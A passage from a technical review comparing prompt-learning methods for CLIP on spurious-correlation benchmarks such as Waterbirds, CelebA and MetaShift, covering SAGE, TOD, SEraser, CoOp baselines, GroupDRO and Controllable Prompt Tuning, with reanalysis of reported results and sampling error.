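SAGE has the best mean on both datasets. With ViT-L/14, picking a template at random also beats both the standard template and all 80 combined. Combining 80 templates raised CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet, but that gain evidently doesn't carry over to the worst group. SAGE does not help every model, since with ResNet-50 on Waterbirds it scores 41.3%, below a random template (45.8%) and all 80 combined (48.4%).

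The theory behind the rule is weaker than the results. Ye and colleagues argue that a biased template gives the right and wrong classes nearly equal probabilities, so a large separation is a sign of low bias. But their own theorem about biased predictions assumes that the correct class has a probability close to zero, which would make the separation large, in favour of the wrong class. A large separation can therefore also come from a classifier that is confident because of the background.

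In an example from Ma and colleagues, CLIP classifies a picture of a deer in a desert as "camel" with 81% confidence. It classifies the deer alone correctly with 97% confidence, but the desert alone as "camel" with 99%. They also tested TPT (Test-time Prompt Tuning), which adjusts a prompt so that CLIP's predictions are confident and agree across several crops of the image. TPT lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 40.0% to 34.4% with ViT-B/32.

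Ye and colleagues have some direct evidence for their score from CelebA, where templates with higher separation tended to have higher worst-group accuracy for all five models. They didn't report the same analysis for Waterbirds, whose strong backgrounds would make it a better test. Still, SAGE needs only the class names and a list of templates, and the text embeddings can be stored after the first use.

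### Bias in the template itself

Template wording can change how CLIP classifies individual images even when average accuracy barely changes. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared bare class names with full prompts on 11 ordinary datasets. The template raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 64.0%, but it also made CLIP misclassify 4.9% of all images that it had classified correctly from the class name alone. The template must therefore have corrected about 6.8% of images. On EuroSAT, a satellite dataset, it caused new errors on 9.8% of images and lowered accuracy from 46.4% to 42.4%.

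Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to template-sample similarity, the cosine similarity between an image and the template with the class name left blank, as in "a photo of a". When they binned EuroSAT images by this similarity, the correlation between similarity and accuracy across bins was 0.9. In another experiment on the same dataset the correlation was -0.98, so a closer match between image and template does not always mean higher accuracy.

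The correlation alone doesn't show that the template causes the errors. A template can change the predicted class only if it shifts the image's similarity to some class texts more than others. Images that resemble the blank template may also be easier or harder to classify for other reasons.

Their remedy uses "empty" prompts such as "a photo of nothing". GPT-4 supplies 100 words or phrases for emptiness, and the method keeps the 25 that are closest to the class names. It then trains CLIP to make each empty prompt equally similar to all images. If $E$ is the set of empty prompts and $N$ the number of images, the loss is

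$$L_{\text{tb}} = -\frac{1}{|E|\,N} \sum_{e \in E} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(x_n \mid e),$$

where $p(x_n \mid e)$ turns the similarities between prompt $e$ and all the images into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is smallest when each probability is $1/N$. Training first minimises this loss without labels, then combines it with cross-entropy on a few labelled images per class.

This method changes both encoders through LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to a model's weights, so it is not prompt learning in the sense used here. Compared with LoRA alone, it raised average accuracy over the 11 datasets from 72.5% to 73.6% with one labelled image per class and from 83.0% to 83.8% with 16. Making the empty prompts uniformly more or less similar to the images lowered accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from evening out the similarities.

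Zhang and colleagues did not measure worst-group accuracy, and there is no strong reason to expect it to improve much, because a classifier can treat "a photo of nothing" the same way for every image and still use water to recognise waterbirds. Their results are more relevant as a warning about baselines, since a template that improves the average can worsen results for a substantial minority of images.

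### Training a prompt on sentences

CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, so a sentence about a waterbird in a forest can stand in for a photograph of one. Sentences are also much easier to balance across groups than photographs. Yang and colleagues' TOD (Text-Only Debiasing) therefore trains a soft prompt entirely on generated text.

For Waterbirds, GPT-4o writes 1,000 short descriptions each of waterbirds, landbirds, land scenery and water scenery. It is instructed to describe only the birds' appearance. The method then joins bird and scenery descriptions at random to make 10,000 training texts, with equal numbers for each of the four combinations. Nobody has to label the texts, because the label and background are known from the lists used to make them. For CelebA, the texts combine hair colour and gender with three other features, such as the eyes or the shape of the face.

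The soft prompt contains both names:

$$t_{i,j} = [v_1, \ldots, v_M, \text{class}_i, \text{attribute}_j].$$

The frozen text encoder embeds the descriptions as well as the prompts, and a ranking loss asks the correct combination $(y, a)$ to beat every other one by a margin $\gamma$:

$$L = \sum_{(i,j) \neq (y,a)} \max\big(0,\; \gamma - p_{y,a} + p_{i,j}\big).$$

At test time, the image encoder replaces the text encoder, and the classifier outputs the class from the most probable combination. Yang and colleagues call this multi-target prediction and introduced it because a prompt trained to predict the class alone could succeed by matching the word "waterbird" in the description. That prompt's loss on the training texts kept falling while its loss on test images rose.

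They tested the two ingredients separately. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, class only | 45.3% | 72.8% | 39.6% | 75.9% |
| Class and attribute, no training | 47.2% | 78.4% | 44.4% | 82.6% |
| Text-only training, class only | 71.5% | 80.0% | 71.5% | 85.0% |
| Text-only training, class and attribute | 87.8% | 85.3% | 84.0% | 86.4% |

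On Waterbirds, naming the background in a hand-written prompt barely changes worst-group accuracy, but naming it in a trained prompt adds 12 to 16 points. The size of this gain is somewhat uncertain because the paper's class-only row lists the same worst-group accuracy, average and gap for both encoders, which may be a copying error. With the full method and ViT-L/14, average accuracy on Waterbirds is 88.8%, only a point above worst-group accuracy.

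A prompt trained on text can do as well as one trained on a small set of real images. Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of prompt on a balanced set of 212 Waterbirds photographs, with 53 per group because the rarest group has so few. Its worst-group accuracy was 1.3 points lower than that of the prompt trained on 10,000 generated sentences. Because the two training sets differed so much in size, the result is mainly evidence that text is easy to generate in large quantities.

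TOD trains without labelled images, but the user has to know the spurious attribute in advance and name it to generate balanced texts. Yang and colleagues also used validation images with group labels to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. The settings look finely tuned, with a learning rate of 0.000103 for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and 0.00015 for ViT-L/14.

A further experiment on CelebA with ResNet-50 relaxed these requirements. The prompt predicted hair colour together with an attribute other than gender, and average validation accuracy determined when tuning stopped. The validation images still needed hair-colour labels, but not gender labels. Worst-group accuracy was 80.7% with heavy makeup as the extra attribute, 83.9% with chubbiness, 84.4% with age and 85.0% with a big nose. The mean of these is 83.5%, compared with 75.9% for the zero-shot prompt and 86.7% with gender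 as the extra attribute.

About 70% of the improvement thus came without any mention of gender, which is encouraging for users who don't know which attribute to worry about. It also suggests that much of the benefit of text-only training on CelebA comes from correcting a poor description of hair colour, and only part from reducing reliance on gender.

### Tuning a prompt on the test image

SEraser (Spurious Feature Eraser) does not train a prompt in advance. Ma and colleagues tune a new one for every test image, starting from "a photo of a". They first make an auxiliary image $x_e$ that shows what the classifier should ignore. For Waterbirds, a segmentation model called Segment Anything separates the bird from the scenery, and the scenery becomes the auxiliary image. The prompt vectors then change to make the prediction for $x_e$ as uncertain as possible, by minimising

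$$L_e = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x_e)\,\|\,\text{uniform}\big) = \ln K - H\big(p(y \mid x_e)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Finally, the tuned prompt classifies the original image.

With two classes, the loss is zero when the scenery is equally similar to both texts, which means $u \cdot f(x_e) = 0$. If the embedding of the scenery is roughly $\mu + a\,s$, this condition removes both the effect of the background and the offset $u \cdot \mu$, leaving only the term for the bird. A prompt that made the predictions for every image uncertain would also satisfy it. To prevent that, Ma and colleagues add a term that rewards confident predictions on the part of the image to keep, and randomly alter the images during tuning.

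| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32, worst group | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32, average | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14, worst group | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 40.0% | 67.7% | 32.9% | 83.7% |
| Zero-shot, background masked | 51.5% | 72.0% | 40.8% | 85.5% |
| SEraser | 65.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 87.8% |

Even with the background masked (middle row), ViT-L/14 gets only 40.8% of the worst group right, so the background can't be the only cause of its errors. Bad segmentation may explain some of them, but the names "waterbird" and "landbird" are probably also a poor fit for many of the birds. That would explain why SEraser does better than masking, since tuning the prompt can also correct the offset.

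A contrasting result on another dataset supports this reading. Ma and colleagues used image generators to make pictures of spiders and crabs, including spiders on beaches. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy was 42.0%, masking the background raised it to 90.4%, and SEraser raised it to 94.7%. "Spider" and "crab" are ordinary words, and the background seems to be almost the whole problem in this dataset. However, the pictures were designed to trigger this kind of mistake, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

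SEraser needs no labels and no name for the spurious attribute, but it needs an indication of which part of each image to ignore. For Waterbirds, Ma and colleagues say the segmentation simulates expert annotation. Two versions that take less work use small patches from the corners of the image, or similar pictures from unrelated datasets, such as aircraft for a task about birds. On difficult classes from three ordinary datasets, using both together raised average accuracy from 25.8% to 40.5%, but Ma and colleagues did not report worst-group accuracy for these versions.

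The segmentation approach was not tested on CelebA and would be hard to apply there, because a person's gender is not a separate region of the face that can be cut out, as a lake can be from a photograph of a duck. SEraser also has to backpropagate through the text encoder for every image it classifies, whereas TOD trains one prompt and can then store its text embeddings.

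## Direct comparisons under ordinary training

Training a CoOp prompt on the average loss sharply lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA, usually raises it on Waterbirds, and leaves it about the same or slightly lower on MetaShift. Linear probes and adapters also do badly on CelebA, so the loss of robustness there is not specific to prompts. Whether a prompt is more robust than a probe is less clear, because several papers reuse probe results from an earlier study, and some of those probes are very weak.

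### The results side by side

The main evidence comes from papers by Jiang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, Phan and colleagues, and Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025, *GroupCoOp*), which ran CoOp as a baseline for their own corrective methods. Zhang and Ré trained probes and adapters but no prompts. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the two kinds of encoder these papers have in common. Every trained classifier in it minimises the average loss. A dagger marks a trained result that appears in more than one paper with the same average accuracy each time. Dashes mark missing combinations.

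| Dataset | Encoder | Study | Zero-shot | Linear probe | CoOp | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 36.6% | 7.9%† | – | 60.8% |
| | | Jiang and colleagues | 40.0% | 7.9%† | 49.1% | – |
| | | Zhu and colleagues | 54.2% | 7.9%† | 61.7% | 61.4% |
| | | Kim and colleagues | 36.6% | 61.2% | 63.4% | 63.0%† |
| | | Phan and colleagues | 44.9% | – | 64.6% | 63.0%† |
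| | ViT-L/14 | Jiang and colleagues | 43.2% | 65.9%† | 58.4% | – |
| | | Zhu and colleagues | 26.5% | 65.9%† | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| | | Kim and colleagues | 25.7% | 65.4% | 76.8% | 76.1%† |
| | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Phan and colleagues | 34.0% | – | 84.3% | 76.1%† |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | Zhang and Ré | 74.0% | 11.9%† | – | 36.1% |
| | | Jiang and colleagues | 62.7% | 11.9%† | 32.2% | – |
| | | Zhu and colleagues | 55.0% | 11.9%† | 35.0% | 60.6% |
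| | | Kim and colleagues | 74.0% | 44.6% | 44.3% | 41.9% |
| | ViT-L/14 | Jiang and colleagues | 82.9% | 28.3%† | 23.9% | – |
| | | Zhu and colleagues | 27.0% | 28.3%† | 26.7% | 54.4% |
| | | Kim and colleagues | 62.1% | 30.4% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | Jiang and colleagues | 84.6% | 23.1% | 83.1% | – |
| | | Zhu and colleagues | 86.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| | | Kim and colleagues | – | 73.9% | 84.1% | – |
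| | ViT-L/14 | Jiang and colleagues | 90.8% | 87.9% | 90.8% | – |
| | | Zhu and colleagues | 93.2% | 84.6% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

Kim and colleagues label their 73.9% on MetaShift only "ERM", so it probably comes from a linear probe, but this is a guess. The zero-shot figures differ mostly because the class texts are worded differently, so the direction of a change is more reliable than its size.

Two of the studies also trained prompts for other models. BLIP, like ALIGN, is an image-and-text model similar to CLIP.

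| Model | Study | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, CoOp | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, CoOp | MetaShift, zero-shot | MetaShift, CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Jiang and colleagues | 45.9% | 54.7% | 69.6% | 28.9% | 89.0% | 83.1% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | Phan and colleagues | 46.8% | 67.2% | – | – | – | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Jiang and colleagues | 45.5% | 40.3% | 78.1% | 32.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
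| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Phan and colleagues | 50.1% | 82.2% | – | – | – | – |
| BLIP | Jiang and colleagues | 15.1% | 45.5% | 64.5% | 28.9% | 90.1% | 87.7% |
| ALIGN | Jiang and colleagues | 53.7% | 26.3% | 75.9% | 22.2% | 89.2% | 81.5% |

### CelebA: the cost falls on blond men

The two tables contain ten comparisons of CoOp with zero-shot classification on CelebA. In nine of them, training lowers worst-group accuracy by 20 to 59 points. The trained prompts all score between 22% and 44%, while the zero-shot scores range from 27% to 83%. Worst-group accuracy after training evidently depends much more on the training data than on the zero-shot score.

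After training, the worst group must be blond men. Blond women make up 12.4% of the test images, so a classifier that got only 44.3% of them right could average at most 93.1%, but every trained prompt averages at least 94.1%.

This also explains the one exception, Zhu and colleagues' ViT-L/14 prompt, whose worst-group accuracy was 27.0% before training and 26.7% after. Blond women were the worst group before training, and training corrected errors on them but introduced errors on another group.

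In Jiang and colleagues' ViT-L/14 results, prompt training raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 94.4%, or about 1,700 more correct answers among 19,962 test images. But the number of blond men classified correctly fell from at least 149 of 180 with zero-shot CLIP to about 43 with the trained prompt. Ordinary training counts every image equally, and by that standard the trained prompt was clearly better.

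Kim and colleagues also tested nearest-neighbour classification, which trains no prompts or weights and gives an image the label of the training images most similar to it. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 24.4% with ResNet-50 and 18.9% with ViT-L/14. CLIP's image embeddings and an unbalanced set of labelled faces are apparently enough to cause low worst-group accuracy.

Ordinary prompt training can greatly improve worst-group accuracy when no group is rare. BREEDS Living-17 has 17 classes of animals, each made up of several kinds, such as gibbons and gorillas among the apes, and the kinds within a class are about equally common in training. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy is 6.0% for zero-shot CLIP, 53.3% for a linear probe, 70.7% for an adapter and 72.0% for CoOp.

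Jiang and colleagues also made heat maps showing which image regions influence the ResNet-50 model. Zero-shot CLIP already relied on parts of the face other than the hair, and CoOp did not focus on the hair either. These few examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the zero-shot classifier's good score on blond men did not come from relying only on hair.

### Waterbirds and MetaShift

On Waterbirds, CoOp beats the zero-shot classifier in 12 of 14 comparisons. The change ranges from a loss of 27 points with ALIGN to a gain of 51 with ViT-L/14 in Kim and colleagues' study. The gains are largest where the zero-shot score is low, so much of the improvement may come from correcting a bad description of the two kinds of bird.

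Of the models compared here, ALIGN's results best fit the idea that the prompt learns the background. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 68.0% to 82.2%, while its worst-group accuracy halved. The pattern was weaker for ViT-B/32, whose average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 81.3% while its worst-group accuracy fell from 45.5% to 40.3%.

Worst-group accuracy can rise while the classifier still relies on the background. Kim and colleagues' ViT-L/14 prompt averages 97.2% accuracy on Waterbirds but misclassifies nearly a quarter of the worst group. Training improved bird recognition overall, but a 20-point gap remains between average and worst-group accuracy.

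In the eight comparisons on MetaShift, worst-group accuracy stays the same in one and falls by 1.3 to 10.8 points in the other seven. Average accuracy changes by no more than 2.6 points in either direction. Zero-shot CLIP already classifies cats and dogs well, so training has little room to improve on it. The consistent direction suggests a small loss in worst-group accuracy, but these studies probably share most of their test images, so the eight comparisons are not independent evidence.

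### Where the weak linear probe comes from

Zhang and Ré first reported the ResNet-50 probe's worst-group accuracies of 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA in 2022. Jiang et al. and Zhu et al. give the same figures and the same average accuracies, 93.5% and 94.7%. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree on all four numbers, so both papers almost certainly reused the earlier results. The two papers also agree on the ViT-L/14 probe's worst-group and average accuracy on both datasets, which suggests that those results come from a single experiment too.

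Zhu and colleagues describe training settings for all the methods they evaluated, including initialization from the zero-shot classifier. Those settings cannot apply to the probe in their table, which someone else trained three years earlier. The table therefore compares this probe with prompts and adapters trained under different conditions.

The probe with 7.9% worst-group accuracy is too weak for a fair comparison with CoOp. Kim and colleagues trained a better probe on the same encoder, reaching 61.2% in the worst group and 96.4% on average, both higher than the first probe's scores. Zhu and colleagues' probes on three other CLIP encoders score between 56.8% and 66.5% on Waterbirds. The 7.9% probe looks more like Sagawa and colleagues' image model after one pass through the training data, which had almost the same scores.

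Incomplete training could well be the cause. Zhang and Ré's formulas divide the adapter's scores, but not the probe's, by CLIP's temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, this makes the adapter's scores 100 times larger. The probe may therefore need much larger weights to make confident predictions, and gradient descent can take a long time to reach them. Until then, the common groups dominate the gradient.

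Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 probe on MetaShift scores 23.1% in the worst group and 71.6% on average, compared with an average of 95.1% for zero-shot CLIP. A classifier that answered "cat" for every indoor picture and "dog" for every outdoor one would be right for 70.7% of the test images, so this probe has learned very little about distinguishing cats from dogs.

Phan and colleagues also report the same adapter results on Waterbirds as Kim and colleagues (63.0% and 76.1%), again with identical averages. Phan and colleagues mark the CLIP results they produced themselves, but not the adapter results. Kim and colleagues' zero-shot scores for ResNet-50 match Zhang and Ré's, as do their probe and adapter scores on Living-17. These experiments have therefore been repeated fewer times than the number of papers suggests.

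### Prompts against properly trained rivals

The best available comparison between a prompt and a probe comes from Kim and colleagues, because their probe scores on Waterbirds and CelebA match no other paper's and they report the variation between training runs. These are worst-group accuracies, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
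|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 61.2 ± 1.5% | 65.4 ± 0.5% | 44.6 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 1.5% |
| Adapter | 63.0 ± 0.4% | 76.1 ± 1.8% | 41.9 ± 4.5% | 40.0 ± 5.6% |
| CoOp, shared vectors | 63.4 ± 0.9% | 76.8 ± 1.0% | 44.3 ± 2.9% | 36.1 ± 2.8% |
| CoOp, vectors per class | 65.0 ± 2.3% | 74.4 ± 2.0% | 43.5 ± 3.9% | 34.8 ± 2.6% |

With ResNet-50, the methods perform about equally well. With ViT-L/14, the prompt scores 11 points higher than the probe on Waterbirds and 6 points higher on CelebA. The adapter does about as well as the prompt throughout, so the prompt's advantage probably doesn't come from having few trained parameters. Unlike the probe, both use the class names, which fits the idea that class names offer some protection, though evidently little on CelebA.

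Giving each class its own vectors instead of shared ones makes no clear difference, so there is no sign here that separate vectors learn the shortcut more readily.

On CelebA, Zhu and colleagues' adapter beat CoOp by 26 points with ResNet-50 and 28 with ViT-L/14, whereas Kim and colleagues found differences of only −2 and 4 points. Zhu and colleagues' adapter transforms the text embeddings as well as the image embeddings, which could explain some of the disagreement.

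Phan and colleagues also compared prompt learning with retraining the last layer of the image encoder on Waterbirds. With ViT-B/16, retraining the last layer changes 393,216 parameters, while learning the prompt changes 8,192. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% for the last layer and 82.2% for the prompt. With ResNet-101, the last layer did better, at 69.4% against 67.2% for the prompt. A difference of this size in the number of trained parameters thus had no consistent effect on worst-group accuracy.

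The second comparison used ResNet-50 with some labels deliberately made wrong. With 20% label noise, a linear probe and a prompt both reached about 70.4% worst-group accuracy. With 40% noise, the probe reached 57.1% and the prompt 58.8%. This again suggests that a well-trained ResNet-50 probe can perform about as well as a prompt. Wu and colleagues found that prompts were far more robust to noise than probes, but they used only 16 images per class, which is a much harder setting for a probe.

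### Why the studies disagree about Waterbirds

CoOp's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 58.4% to 84.3% across experiments with versions of ViT-L/14. The table shows how the experiments differed. For Kim and colleagues, it gives the number of vectors they used for their own method. They presumably used the same number for CoOp.

| Study | Vectors | Image width in pixels | Average | Worst group |
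|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 6 | 224 | 90.8% | 58.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 16 | 224 | 97.3% | 74.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 | 224 | 97.2% | 76.8% |
| Phan and colleagues | 16 | 336 | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The number of vectors does not explain the range of scores, because the shortest prompt has the second-highest score. Image resolution is unlikely to be the main reason for Phan and colleagues' lead, since they got 82.2% with ViT-B/16, a smaller encoder that takes images 224 pixels wide.

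The choice of checkpoint is a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues evaluate the model after every epoch and keep the checkpoint with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Phan and colleagues describe the same rule for their main comparison. Jiang and colleagues list CoOp as using no group labels in training or validation, and their CoOp scores are the lowest for both encoders on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Even with an ordinary training loss, selecting a prompt by worst-group validation accuracy gives it an advantage that is unavailable without group labels.

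But checkpoint choice does not explain Jiang and colleagues' low *average* on Waterbirds. Choosing a checkpoint without group labels should give a higher average than in the other studies, yet theirs is more than 6 points lower. Reliance on the background can account for at most 2.1 of the 9.2 points by which their average falls short of 100%, because the two groups in which bird and background conflict have a combined weight of only 5% and an accuracy of at least 58.4%. The remaining 7 points or more come from errors on pictures in which bird and background match, such as landbirds on land.

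This calculation assumes that Jiang and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, as their zero-shot result implies. The worst group in that result is one of the two landbird groups, at 43.2%. That would limit an unweighted average to 77.9%, but they report an average of 84.0%.

The most likely explanation is that Jiang and colleagues' prompt had not finished training. It started from random vectors, while Zhu and colleagues started from a hand-written prompt, and both trained for about 3,800 steps. Jiang and colleagues also used a higher temperature, which makes the gradients smaller. Their Waterbirds result for CoOp is therefore weak evidence that probes beat fully trained prompts. This objection does not apply to CelebA, where their averages are in line with the other studies.

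Phan and colleagues' ResNet-50 prompt also has a low average accuracy, 85.7%, but its worst-group accuracy is 64.6%. In their case, the cause could be an early checkpoint chosen for its worst-group accuracy.

Differences of ten points in worst-group accuracy may be normal between laboratories, even with similar settings. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*) and Phan and colleagues both used a different kind of prompt from CoOp's. They trained vectors inside a ViT-B/16 image encoder, together with a new classifier and without a text encoder. For Waterbirds, both teams used the same learning rate, batch size and number of vectors. With ordinary training, Zhao and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.0% after 20 passes through the data, and Phan and colleagues reached 64.4% after 100. On CelebA the figures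 were 67.4% and 58.3%. Zhao and colleagues' shorter training may have helped, but the experiments could also differ in other details.

### How large a difference has to be

If a classifier is right with probability $p$ on each of $n$ test images from a group, its measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The true accuracy is usually within two standard errors of the measured one. The table applies this to the rarest group in each dataset, at accuracies typical of the results above. The validation counts come from Phan and colleagues for Waterbirds and CelebA, and from Zhao and colleagues for MetaShift.

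| Rarest group | Test images | Effect of one image | Standard error | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 642 | 0.2 points | 1.9 points at 65% | 133 |
| Blond men | 180 | 0.6 points | 3.2 points at 25% | 182 |
| Outdoor cats | 65 | 1.5 points | 3.7 points at 90% | 33 |

The drop on CelebA is too large to be sampling error. Even the smallest of the nine drops, 20 points, is about four times the standard error of the difference. On Waterbirds, the prompt's 11-point lead over the probe in Kim and colleagues' study with ViT-L/14 is also more than four standard errors. On MetaShift, however, a 3-point difference amounts to two cat images, and the 1.5 points that Jiang and colleagues' ResNet-50 prompt lost there amount to one.

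The standard deviations that Kim and colleagues report come from repeated training runs evaluated on the same test images, so they do not include this sampling error. On Waterbirds, CoOp with ResNet-50 varies by only 0.9 points between runs, while the sampling error is about twice that.

Two classifiers tested on the same images can be compared more precisely, because only the images on which they disagree matter. If they disagree on $d$ images and are equally good, the difference in their number of correct answers has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d}$. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, Kim and colleagues' prompt classified about 10 more blond men correctly than their probe. That difference would be 2.2 standard errors if the two disagreed on 20 men, but only 1.1 if they disagreed on 80. The published accuracies are not enough to tell which number is closer.

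Worst-group accuracy is also harder to interpret when several groups are almost equally difficult, because the worst group can change during training. Zhu and colleagues' ViT-L/14 scores on MetaShift are 93.2% before training and 91.9% after. The first matches 178 of the 191 indoor dogs and no whole number in any other group. The second matches either 251 of the 273 outdoor dogs or 317 of the 345 indoor cats, and no whole number of indoor dogs or outdoor cats. The 1.3-point drop therefore compares different groups, and the worst group after training is apparently one of the common ones, whereas reliance on the background would make a rare group the worst.

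Small validation sets also make checkpoint selection unreliable. With 33 images of outdoor cats, one image changes the validation score by 3 points. If a team picks the best of 100 checkpoints, that checkpoint may have scored highest partly by chance.

### Staying close to the zero-shot classifier

Almost all of these comparisons use CoOp as the prompt learning method. Jiang et al., Zhu et al. and Kim et al. do not list CoCoOp, KgCoOp or MaPLe among their baselines, so their results do not show whether those methods would avoid the collapse on CelebA.

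The nearest substitute is WiSE-FT, which mixes the zero-shot classifier with a trained linear probe. Its vector for class $k$ is

$$(1-\alpha)\, w_k + \alpha\, \beta_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the text embedding, $\beta_k$ is the probe's class vector and $\alpha$ sets the share of the probe. Like KgCoOp's penalty, it keeps the trained classifier near the hand-written prompt. Zhu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues report identical figures for it on Waterbirds and CelebA, so they count as one experiment.

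On CelebA, WiSE-FT has a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% with ResNet-50 and 80.0% with ViT-L/14, far above any of the probes or prompts trained on the average loss. With ResNet-50, it also beats the zero-shot classifier's 74.0%. A mixture of this classifier and the probe can beat both because they make opposite mistakes. The zero-shot classifier gets 18% of the test images wrong although only 13% of them show blond people, so it must call many non-blond people blond, while the probe misses most of the blond men.

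The benefit does not extend to Waterbirds. With ViT-L/14, WiSE-FT scores 65.9% in the worst group and 97.6% on average, the same as the probe, so the mixture probably contains little or nothing of the zero-shot classifier. Its worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 is only 49.8%. On MetaShift, the ResNet-50 mixture scores the same as the zero-shot classifier. These results suggest that a penalty like KgCoOp's would help on CelebA but could limit a prompt's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

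## Training prompts with known group labels

A soft prompt becomes much more robust when its training objective accounts for the groups. On Waterbirds, Phan and colleagues trained the same 16 vectors once on the average loss and once with GroupDRO, which minimises the highest group loss. GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 64.6% to 76.7% with ResNet-50 and from 84.3% to 90.5% with ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels. Ordinary training therefore misses more robust prompts that work with the same frozen text encoder. But GroupDRO requires a background label for every training image.

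### GroupDRO's update

Let $v$ stand for all the prompt vectors and $\ell_g(v)$ for the mean loss in group $g$. GroupDRO looks for the $v$ that makes $\max_g \ell_g(v)$ as small as possible. Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight $q_g$, with the weights adding up to 1. If every batch contains all the groups, one training step amounts to

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell_g(v))}{\sum_h q_h \exp(\eta_q \ell_h(v))}, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \eta \sum_g q_g \nabla_v \ell_g(v).$$

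The first update shifts weight towards groups with high losses. The second changes the prompt vectors, using gradients that pass through the frozen text encoder as in CoOp. Group sizes do not appear in either formula, so the 56 waterbirds on land can receive more weight than the 3,498 landbirds on land. The classifier does not need group labels at test time.

Phan and colleagues describe GroupDRO by a simpler rule, in which each step uses only the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues chose to adjust the group weights gradually because an earlier algorithm of that kind was sometimes unstable. Gradual weights can still end up almost entirely on the group with the highest loss. If one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, then with $\eta_q = 0.01$ the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 148 in 500 steps.

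### When following the worst group fails

GroupDRO can stop helping when a flexible model memorises the training set, because the loss is then near zero in every group and the objective no longer favours one solution over another. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on CelebA when they trained a whole ResNet-50 with standard settings. GroupDRO and ordinary training both reached nearly perfect training accuracy but only 41.1% worst-group test accuracy. Early stopping raised GroupDRO's worst-group test accuracy to 88.3%.

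Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. In a Waterbirds model with a strong penalty on large weights, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. This gives small groups more weight during training, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. When $C$ was too large, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

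A high loss can also come from wrong labels. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, trained a linear classifier on three artificial groups and flipped 20% of the labels in one of them. The classifier could not fit the flipped labels, so that group always had the highest loss and GroupDRO trained only on it. In another test, GroupDRO gave half of its weight to a group with two examples. The paper's alternative, CGD, favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups. CGD reached a lower worst-group loss than GroupDRO in both tests (0.25 against 0.35, and 0.59 against 0.77).

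A soft prompt has few parameters, so it should be less able to memorise its training data, but it is just as exposed to wrong labels. When groups have equal weight, one mislabelled image among the 56 waterbirds on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. Phan and colleagues show overfitting on Waterbirds when training a whole ResNet-50, whose accuracy on the rarest group fell from 91% to 88% as training continued. They do not show how this accuracy changes when training a prompt.

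### Controllable Prompt Tuning

Phan and colleagues' own method, Controllable Prompt Tuning (CPT), keeps CoOp's prompt and replaces the rule for weighting the groups. Each step starts from the vector of group losses, $(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_K)$, and turns it into proportions:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all the losses are equal, so raising it evens them out. Subtracting a small multiple of the following direction from the prompt vectors raises it fastest:

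$$d_{\text{ent}} = \sum_k p_k\big(\ln p_k + H(p)\big)\, \nabla \ell_k.$$

The coefficients in this sum always add up to zero. If the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.6 for landbirds on water, 1.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water, the coefficients are about −0.09, −0.03, +0.20 and −0.08. A step in this direction pushes the loss on waterbirds on land down and the other three losses up. Entropy alone is a poor objective because it is just as high when the classifier is equally bad in every group as when it is equally good.

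CPT therefore uses the entropy direction only as a guide. The actual step is a weighted average of the group gradients, $d(w) = \sum_k w_k \nabla \ell_k$, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. CPT picks the weights that make $d(w) \cdot d_{\text{ent}}$ as large as possible, subject to two conditions:

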